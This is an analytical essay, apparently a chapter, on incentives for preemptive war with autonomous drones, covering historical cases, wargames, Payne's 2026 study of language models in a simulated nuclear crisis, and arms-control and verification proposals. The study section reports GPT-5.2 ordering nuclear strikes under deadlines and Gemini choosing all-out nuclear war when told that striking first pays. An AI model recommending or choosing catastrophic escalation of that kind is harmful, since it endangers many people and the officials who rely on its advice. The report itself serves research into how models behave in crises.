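Reiter found three preemptive wars among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 in the Correlates of War list, a standard catalog of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He counted a war as preemptive if the attacker started it mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. The three were World War I, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

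Reiter gives a political explanation for the low number. A government that attacks first looks like the aggressor, so it risks losing allies, arms supplies and support at home. That risk can outweigh the military advantage of striking first. He also found other motives for fighting in all three wars, so fear of an imminent attack was not the only cause of any of them.

Reluctance to start a war seems to restrain preventive attacks too. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949 but did not use its monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the Pentagon, gives a strong moral aversion to starting a war as probably the most important reason.

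Historians could dispute two of Reiter's three cases, and a strict reader might keep only the 1967 war. In 1914 Germany feared Russia's growing strength, which was a preventive motive rather than a preemptive one. In 1950 American troops were advancing toward the Chinese border, but Mao may have feared what they would do over the following years more than an attack that winter.

Reiter left out wars in which fear of an attack was a secondary motive, so a looser rule would count more wars. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, classed between 19% and 33% of 79 wars (roughly 15 to 26) as preemptive or preventive, depending on the coding rules. But these totals combine the two motives, and if preventive wars are more common, as Fearon believes, the totals may include few attackers who expected to be attacked soon.

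A bigger problem with counting wars is that it doesn't measure how often leaders strike when they expect an attack and believe striking first would help a great deal, which is what the fifth premise is about. Reiter's figure is the share of wars that began this way. That share would be low even if leaders in that position usually struck, as long as they were rarely in it. For example, if leaders were in that position only six times between 1816 and 1980 and struck three times, they would have struck half the time, but preemption would still account for fewer than one war in twenty. Nobody has a reliable count of the times leaders feared an attack and waited.

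Fear can also do damage without starting a war. Governments that worry about a surprise attack put forces on alert, hide their plans, and cut short negotiations that might have given the enemy time to prepare. A list of wars leaves out crises in which all of this happened but both sides backed down.

Studies of weapons technology are also inconclusive. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) found mixed support for the idea that war is more likely when attacking is easier than defending. A RAND report for the US Air Force concluded that individual technologies typically make it easier for deterrence to fail but aren't the main cause of its failure.

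Reiter's study is still good evidence against the view that any small incident in a crisis will start a war. It is weaker evidence about fleets of fragile drones with accurate missiles, because few armed forces before 1980 were so easy to destroy in a single strike, though the Egyptian air force in 1967 was nearly as vulnerable.

### Israel strikes in 1967 and waits in 1973

In May 1967 Egypt moved troops into the Sinai, told UN peacekeepers to leave, and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel called up its reservists. Its generals wanted to attack at once, but the cabinet split evenly and put off the decision, partly because President Lyndon Johnson had warned Israel against acting alone. The cabinet voted for war on June 4. The next morning Israeli jets destroyed most of Egypt's air force within hours, nearly all of it on the ground.

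It is unclear whether Egypt was about to attack Israel in 1967. According to the historian Michael Oren, Egyptian commanders had planned an offensive for late May, and President Gamal Abdel Nasser called it off. Menachem Begin, who was in the Israeli cabinet that voted for war, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in the Sinai did not prove that Nasser was going to attack. American intelligence agencies expected Israel to win even if Egypt attacked first.

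But the gain from attacking first was very large. Egypt's aircraft stood in the open, and whichever air force caught the other on its runways would control the sky for the rest of the war. Waiting also strained Israel's economy, since the reservists were most of its army and much of its workforce. In Schelling's terms, the difference between striking and being struck was big enough to justify attacking even if the odds of an Egyptian attack were only moderate. So the third premise of the preemption argument can hold in a real war, and leaders can act on it.

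In 1967 the faster air force struck first, although James Johnson expected the slower side to do so. Israeli ground crews could refuel and rearm a jet in about ten minutes, and some jets flew four missions a day, while Egyptian crews took much longer. This speed made a first strike more rewarding for Israel, because the same few jets could hit one airfield after another before Egypt recovered.

Israel's leaders had far better evidence of an attack six years later. Before dawn on October 6, 1973, the head of Israeli foreign intelligence reported that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff, David Elazar, asked for permission to bomb Syria first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, telling her colleagues that Israel would need foreign help and that nobody would give it if Israel fired first. She approved a large call-up of reservists instead, and the attack came at about two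 in the afternoon.

Israel lost more than 2,500 soldiers in the 1973 war. It also received an American airlift of weapons, which began eight days after Egypt and Syria attacked. We can't know whether the United States would have sent the weapons if Israel had struck first on the morning of the attack, or how many of those soldiers a first strike would have saved.

Two explanations could account for why Israel struck first in 1967 but not in 1973. Reiter's is that attacking first would have done Israel too much political harm. The other is that the military case for striking first had weakened. Israel had held the Sinai since 1967, so an Egyptian attack would begin far from Israeli cities and be less disastrous, and Egypt had built concrete shelters for its aircraft, so a first strike would have destroyed fewer of them. But Elazar still thought a strike was worth making, and Meir gave a political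 reason for deciding against it, so Reiter's explanation seems to fit the decision better.

Meir had about ten hours of warning. A preemptive strike depends on warning of some kind, because leaders can't preempt an attack they don't see coming. If South's swarm could attack without visible preparation, North's leaders would have more to fear but wouldn't know when to act. They would be deciding based on a general suspicion, which is when being wrong is most politically damaging.

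### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and senior commanders on June 13, 2025, and its government called the attack preemptive. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu justified it mostly by citing future threats. He said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, could build a weapon within months or a year, and was increasing its production of missiles. In March the US director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The United States joined the attack on June 22, bombing three nuclear sites, and President Trump said the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium.

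Netanyahu's argument did not depend on Iran having an attack planned for that summer, so the motive was preventive, whatever the government called it. Israel also had an opportunity, because its strikes in October 2024 had damaged Iran's air defenses and Iran's ally Hezbollah had just lost a war with Israel.

The explanations for the attack of February 28, 2026, are harder to classify. Israel again called its attack "preemptive". Trump said the goal was to eliminate imminent threats, but he also mentioned missiles that might soon reach the United States, and he urged Iranians to take over their government. Stopping a future missile threat is a preventive motive, and changing the government is a political aim that doesn't depend on fear of an attack.

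Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a different account two days later. He said Washington knew that Israel was going to attack, expected Iran to respond by hitting American forces, and believed it would lose more people if it waited. Rubio was describing a first-strike advantage, since a missile launcher that American aircraft destroy on the first morning can't fire at an American base. But the danger he described came from an ally's plan to start the war, so Washington could have tried to remove it by stopping Israel.

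According to Reuters, Pentagon officials told congressional staff that they had no intelligence showing Iran planned to attack American forces first. Trump said he thought Iran would have attacked first. Iran did fire at American bases within hours of being attacked, but that shows only that it would retaliate. On the public evidence, prevention and opportunity explain the decision better than fear of an imminent Iranian attack, though Rubio's account is a partial exception.

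None of these officials said they attacked because Iran could decide or react faster. That would have been a strange claim, since Israel and the United States had better sensors, aircraft and software. Both governments also prepared for weeks or longer, so saving a minute on each target can't have determined whether they went to war.

AI might also have influenced the choice by making an attack look easier. The Associated Press reported that Israel used AI to sift intelligence for targets before the 2025 strikes, and American forces used Maven in 2026. Leaders are more likely to approve an attack if they expect its opening to be quick and crushing. The New York Times reported that the attackers changed the hour of the 2026 strike to catch a meeting of senior Iranian leaders, so being able to act on fresh intelligence affected the timing. No public evidence shows that either government would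 have held back without the software, but the records of their deliberations are secret, and such evidence could emerge if they are released.

### Games about aircraft without crews

Wargames let researchers watch people make the kinds of choices that governments make in private. The best-known wargames about drones mostly study the effect of having no crew on board.

CNAS's *Game of Drones* (2016) describes a two-day wargame held at the National Defense University in October 2015. The players were experts from armed forces, universities, the media and international organizations. They formed four teams of six to eight people, representing two major powers, a minor power and a non-state group. The teams met one another in 12 scenarios. In each move they had 20 minutes to decide what to do, and referees then took ten minutes to work out the result.

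Drones made the state teams more willing to act. They flew drones over enemy territory and joined small conflicts that they might have stayed out of if pilots had been at risk. They also shot down the other side's drones without hesitation, and CNAS found that this risked little backlash. Teams that tried to escort a drone out of their airspace instead had trouble because they didn't know how to contact its operator. To show resolve, teams tended to send crewed aircraft.

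This game tested the effect of removing the crew. The teams could use only existing technology, and a player with 20 minutes to think isn't under machine-speed pressure. CNAS also ran no matching scenarios without drones, so the claim that drones encouraged risk rests partly on what players said they would have done without them. The game supports Altmann and Sauer's point that low casualties make force more tempting, but it isn't evidence of whether a slow side would strike a fast one.

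In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a US Air Force reserve officer, added the comparison that CNAS lacked. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team played a planning staff at an American air operations center during a crisis between two invented countries, one of them a US ally. The other country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, and the team had 30 minutes to plan a response. The aircraft was an MC-12 with four people on board in three of the games and a drone in the other four, according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019).

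Lin-Greenberg expected that losing a drone would cause less anger and less desire to weaken the enemy's forces than losing a crew, and therefore milder retaliation. The games and his survey experiments with military officers supported this. He acknowledges that seven games are very few. Even if every team that lost a crew had planned a harsher response than every team that lost a drone, random assignment alone would produce that split one time in 35.

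Real incidents also suggest that states retaliate less when they lose a drone than when they lose a crewed aircraft. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia did not visibly respond. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack, and Trump stressed that nobody had been on board. But the pattern has exceptions. When North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, the United States sent a large fleet to the area but never struck back.

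These results support Leys's suggestion that clashes between drones will be more common but less dangerous. But they concern retaliation for one lost aircraft, and a swarm could destroy hundreds. Lin-Greenberg thinks repeated attacks could bring a stronger response once the losses seriously weaken a force, and that a country with a small fleet would reach that point sooner. North would have reached it if it lost every drone over the strait in one morning.

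His games also used remote-controlled aircraft, so they didn't test the effect of autonomy. His 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, draws on the games, surveys and historical cases. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he lists the effect of more autonomous drones as an open question. A government can treat the loss of a machine as minor, but that may be harder if another machine fired autonomously and nobody can explain why.

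### Games with autonomous weapons

RAND, an American research organization, did include autonomy and speed in the wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players could vary how autonomous their forces were, and they did so to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The report also suggests that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, which fits the CNAS players' preference for using crewed aircraft to show resolve.

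The game gives some support to Altmann and Sauer's warning about unintended escalation, but not to Johnson's argument, which needs players who see a faster enemy and deliberately attack first. RAND calls the report exploratory, and one game can show only that such escalation is possible. In any human game about machine speed, the rules or the referees also have to determine what the fast weapons did, because people can't act in a fraction of a second. If the designers assume that software will overreact, the game will produce overreactions.

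The players' use of autonomy as a signal may matter more than the escalation, because they chose it. North might switch its drones over the strait to autonomous mode to show that it wouldn't back down. South could take the switch as a warning, or as preparation for an attack. If South couldn't see the switch, North would have accepted a greater risk of an accident and gained nothing.

In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) compared remote control with autonomy more directly. They changed the rules of a commercial tabletop wargame about ground combat so that players could command remotely operated or fully autonomous fighting vehicles. The experiment examined how the vehicles performed in engagements between companies, units of perhaps 150 soldiers. The results are relevant to who wins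 a battle, but the players weren't acting as leaders deciding whether to start one.

A direct test of the fifth premise would be fairly simple to design. Researchers would give many teams the same crisis, vary only how fast the enemy's weapons react, and count how many teams attack, wait, disperse their forces or automate them. None of these games did that, so the human experiments so far provide a good deal of evidence about drones without crews but very little about fear of a faster enemy.

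### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in all.

In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then produced a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At the nuclear levels, an accident had a 5% to 15% chance of pushing the action one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

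Nine games had no deadline other than a general limit of 40 turns. In the other 12 the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory when it arrived won. The wins in games between different models were as follows:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

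GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Payne scored each action on a scale where 450 is a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest action per game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline, counting the game against itself, and in all eight games with a deadline. In a contest over mineral rights, it was behind on the last turn and ordered a limited nuclear strike, writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat," and won. It also reached all-out nuclear war in two games, both times because an accident raised a lower choice to the maximum.

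The deadlines limited the number of turns, so a model could reason for as long on its last turn as on its first. Payne therefore tested what happens when a player is about to run out of chances, which is closer to a preventive motive than to the pressure on an operator with seven seconds. The effect of the deadline is also mixed up with the effect of the story, because each scenario either always had a deadline or never had one, and two of the four with deadlines told the models that losing meant the destruction of their country or government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects, though he thinks the models' consistency across scenarios points to the deadline.

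In a scenario about preemption, each model was told that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike, that the side that struck first "will likely survive and dominate", and that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn of one game. Claude won a game against Gemini in which it began by returning its forces to their starting positions. Its stated reason for doing so was that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on a mistake could cause the war it was trying to prevent.

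The prompt supplied the third and fourth premises of the preemption argument, so the game could test only the fifth. Even then, not all the models struck. Gemini's choice shows that a model can follow the argument to its conclusion when told that the premises are true. Claude's opening resembles that of a careful official, who would ask how good the intelligence is.

The scoring also favored aggression. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A model could therefore win by destroying its opponent's cities, without having to govern a country after a nuclear war. That may help explain why no model chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up. Payne also reports that the side he designated as the aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models, which he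 calls a modest advantage, but chance alone would give nine. Both sides also moved simultaneously, so the figure doesn't measure the value of striking first.

Payne is interested in models partly because they can easily play thousands of crisis games. Using them to explore real crises requires evidence that they choose as people do, and an earlier study he cites suggests they may not. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a crisis between the United States and China to language models and national security experts. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Kennedy and Khrushchev feared that a nuclear war would kill them and devastate everyone else. Descriptions of that fear appear in a model's training text, but nothing happens to the model when it loses. Meir's worry about losing American help also has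 no real equivalent in a two-player game without allies who can withdraw their support.

The results are even less informative about the drones over the strait, whose software classifies objects, steers and fires without taking its country's reputation into account. They apply more closely to a headquarters where officers ask a language model for options during a crisis. Mentioning a deadline in the request might produce a more violent list of options, and the officers could check for that by repeating the request without the deadline.

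## Limits and agreements meant to reduce the incentive

Altmann and Sauer want states to end the race for speed by agreeing to a legally binding ban on deploying and using autonomous weapons. Remote-controlled weapons would remain legal. One precedent is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which outlawed one use of lasers and left armed forces free to use them for everything else.

If a ban meant that South's operators also had to approve every shot, North's leaders would no longer have reason to believe they faced a faster enemy, provided they trusted South to comply. The fourth premise of the preemption argument would then fail. The ban wouldn't affect the first two premises, because it wouldn't make human control any faster.

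But a ban could strengthen the third premise, that firing first gives an advantage. Suppose operators on both sides need a superior's approval, which takes over a minute, and missiles take ten seconds to arrive. Whichever fleet fires first then destroys the other before it can fire back. When South's drones were autonomous, only South could do this, because its drones would have fired back at once if North attacked. If the fleets are fragile and close together, a ban would therefore end North's fear of a faster enemy but give North a better reason to shoot first.

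Advance authority to return fire would again remove most of the problem, and automatic defenses would also help. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) would exempt supervised systems that intercept missiles and shells when people are too slow to respond. But its examples protect places and vehicles with people in them, so the drones over the strait might not qualify.

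### Checking an attack afterwards

Autonomy can be just a software setting, so inspecting and counting drones, as was done with tanks and missiles under older treaties, doesn't show whether they need an operator. No state would let foreigners read the software that runs its weapons. Even if one did, it could load a different version minutes after the inspectors left.

In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) concedes that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible. But around 40 countries already have armed drones, and he doesn't expect them to give the drones up soon.

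He and Mark Gubrud, a physicist, therefore proposed checking whether a person controlled each attack after it has happened. If South belonged to such a treaty, the scheme would work like this:

1. A South operator selects a target and orders the shot. The control station saves what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. South keeps this record.
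2. Software computes a hash of the record, a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes even one bit. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. A tamper-proof device at the station stores the hash with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open for anyone to examine.
4. The station sends the code and the time to a second glass box on the drone, which also logs when the drone fired. The order must come before the shot, and the code's arrival shows that the link was working.
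5. Inspectors from a treaty organization collect the codes on regular visits. The codes tell them nothing about South's tactics.
6. Months later, the organization asks for the records of some attacks, which it picks at random or because another state has complained. It computes the hash again. If the codes match, South hasn't altered the record.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the record was accurate when it was made. An operator who approved whatever the software proposed would still leave a complete set of codes, though the record would show how long the operator looked before ordering the shot.

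Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. That is plausible for a Reaper but less so for cheap drones that an army loses by the thousand, because the 2013 proposal would have the treaty organization register every weapon and inspect its box.

Drones that explode on their targets are also a problem. Altmann would have them send their data to the control station just before the attack, but many Ukrainian drones fly their last few hundred meters through jamming, which keeps them from sending anything. He says the rules for such weapons still have to be worked out.

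### A complaint about South's drones

Suppose both countries have joined the treaty, and South's drones shoot down twelve of North's. North's radar shows that South fired within two seconds of the fleets meeting. Altmann's signs of cheating include reactions that seem too fast for people and swarms that split into more independent groups than the available operators could plausibly control. North complains, and the organization asks South for its records.

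If South produces twelve matching records showing that an operator ordered each shot, North's accusation fails. If South refuses, or one shot has no code, South has to explain why to every other member. Without the boxes, the two governments could accuse each other for years without proving anything.

The answer may not calm anyone, though. Leys pointed out that a possible malfunction gives leaders a respectable reason not to retaliate. A record proving that a South officer ordered the attack would remove that reason.

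The answer would also come late. Because live monitoring might help the enemy, Altmann wants the organization to wait until the data no longer matters to the fighting, which could take months. And before the first shot, there is no attack to check. North's commanders want to know what South's drones will do in the next ten minutes, and they can't tell from a year of clean records whether South changed the software last night.

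The best reply is that the prospect of exposure would keep most states from cheating, so North would have less to fear when a crisis began. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argue that records, inspections and national intelligence together would make the risks of cheating outweigh its "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits." This should work on a government that expects to deal with the other members for years, but it is much less likely to work on one about to start a war it expects to win in a day. The boxes could therefore slow the spread of autonomous weapons in peacetime, but they would do little to change North's beliefs in the crisis.

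### If South cheats

The main objection to a ban is that a state obeying it could lose to one that doesn't. South might keep its operators at their consoles for years while storing an autonomous version of the software, then load it the night before a war. North, which obeyed, would have no such software and no officers trained to use it. Altmann accepts that fear of this could lead even honest governments to secretly keep forbidden weapons.

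Gubrud and Altmann reply that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. This works only if the treaty forbids testing. Their own draft does, but the ban that Altmann and Sauer proposed in 2017 covers deployment and use, and they say only in a note that there are valid arguments for extending it to development and testing. Without that extension, South could perfect its software legally and openly. Even with it, South could do much of the work in simulation, but software tested only against simulated enemies might fail against real ones.

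Cheating would also give South, at most, the advantage of machine speed. If North's operators have advance authority and a good satellite link, that advantage is only about six seconds per attack. Those seconds matter mainly at close range or in a mass attack, but that is also when machine speed is most dangerous, so a ban would be hardest to keep where it was most needed. Altmann and Sauer can't easily call the benefits of cheating hypothetical, since they think speed is undoubtedly a tactical advantage.

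Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly obey some bans that have no verification, such as those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, but those weapons were easy to give up. A better answer to the objection is that without a ban South wouldn't need to cheat. It would have autonomous drones in service after years of open testing. North would be better off without a treaty only if it used its freedom to build equally good drones, and then the two fleets could have the accident that Altmann and Sauer fear.

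### Rules that the other side can watch

Some agreements avoid the software problem because they cover where drones go and what they do. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre point out in a 2021 CNAS paper that other countries can observe a drone's behavior but not its code.

One of their suggestions is to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as a demilitarized zone or an area where territorial claims overlap. In the strait, North's operators need about 68 seconds to get a shot approved, and a missile covers about 20 kilometers in that time. If the fleets stayed 25 kilometers apart, North's operators could ask a superior and still fire back before South's missiles arrived, as long as they noticed the launch. This rule would weaken both the second and third premises, and either side could check compliance by radar.

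Withdrawing drones is politically difficult because the most dangerous places are those that two countries both claim, and a government that withdraws may seem to be giving up its claim.

Altmann and Sauer also considered limiting or forbidding encounters between autonomous swarms and putting nuclear weapons off limits as targets. They thought any state with autonomous weapons would reject these limits because it would lose too much military capability. They may have been too pessimistic about a buffer zone, which would let both sides keep their fleets.

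A promise to spare nuclear forces would reduce what North stands to lose by waiting, but North can't see a list of forbidden targets in South's software. It could see drones circling over the roads its missile trucks use, so a rule against flying there would reassure it more. South would also have to spare the coastal radar that serves both North's aircraft and its nuclear warning system, which would be a real sacrifice in a war. (Promises of human control over nuclear weapons don't settle this, and CNAS warns that ruling out automatic retaliation might give a government that fears decapitation more reason to strike first.)

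Horowitz's main proposal is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. He and Scharre model it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies followed common rules when their ships met. States would agree on how their drones behave near each other, tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and set up a hotline between their armed forces. The hotline couldn't stop a ten-second exchange of fire, but it could help in the hour afterwards, when North's leaders have lost a dozen drones and have to decide what the loss means. The hotline therefore mainly addresses the fifth premise, that fear moves leaders to strike.

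The paper also describes a "shoot-second" posture, in which autonomous systems fire only if someone fires on them. If both sides adopted it, neither fleet would start a battle on purpose. Machine speed makes this rule easier to follow, because a side that can respond quickly risks less by waiting. The rule wouldn't prevent the accident with the glint, since the software would misclassify the glint as enemy fire and shoot back.

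States may also break such rules when obeying them is dangerous. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of submarines in World War I, which were legally required to follow certain procedures before attacking merchant ships. Surfacing to comply exposed them to attack, so unrestricted submarine warfare followed. A fleet that one salvo can destroy faces a similar danger if its operators react slowly.

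Drones could also use lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. But South could send the wrong signal, and North might misunderstand a correct one.

Earlier agreements have had modest results. Horowitz writes that the 1972 U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict, and he expects a similar agreement on autonomous systems to work best in peacetime. China and the United States signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between them continued. Still, an incidents agreement needs only two governments, and neither has to give up a weapon.

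### Making it safer to wait

North can also act alone to reduce its own incentive to strike first. In the earlier example, each side has 200 drones with one missile each, and nine in ten missiles hit. If all of North's drones are over the strait, South's first salvo destroys 180. If North instead keeps half of them at scattered airfields out of range, South fires at the 100 it can reach and destroys 90. That leaves North with 110 armed drones and South with 100 missiles.

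An attack that would have won the battle now leaves the two sides about even. That weakens the third premise whatever software South uses and without requiring North to trust anyone.

Dispersal would leave North with fewer drones over the strait on an ordinary day, and scattered airfields need more crews and guards. If North waits until a crisis to disperse its drones, South may think North is preparing to attack. Interceptors can also make waiting safer, though moderately good ones might tempt their owner to strike first. On balance, dispersing early looks like the most dependable of these measures, because it works even if South cheats.

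### The talks in Geneva

By 2021, the diplomatic debate had moved from banning a type of weapon toward requiring human control. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, supports this change because almost any weapon can have autonomous functions. The amount of control required would depend on the situation. A frigate that briefly lets software shoot at incoming missiles on the open sea could still count as under human control. In a city, a person would have to order each shot from a tank gun.

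Sauer thinks the great powers should want such a rule for their own sake, because people can stop an escalation that software would continue. He says they resist because armed forces expect autonomy to change how they fight, whereas blinding lasers were a niche weapon. He wants public pressure to overcome this resistance and cites a 2018 survey in which 61% of respondents worldwide opposed autonomous weapons. Their main objection was moral, however, and had little to do with escalation.

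The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. A treaty on those lines could leave South's fleet legal, because drones in the strait shoot at other drones. The restrictions might still help, since, according to Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*, the Red Cross would limit the targets, area and duration of an autonomous weapon's use and require an effective way to switch it off.

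On November 21, 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that government experts have two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

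Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Al Bayan, citing Reuters, says that about 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, arguing that existing humanitarian law is enough. Russia also disputed the agenda on the first day. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains that the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

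The American and Russian positions have changed little in five years. At the previous review conference, in December 2021, the United States preferred a nonbinding text and Russia didn't want to commit itself in advance, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. But both have now accepted that work on a text should begin, which the earlier talks did not achieve.

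If consensus fails again in 2028, willing states could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for antipersonnel mines. The treaty might put pressure on other states but would not bind them. If North joined and South stayed out, North would have to keep its operators in control, while South could automate its whole fleet without breaking any promise.
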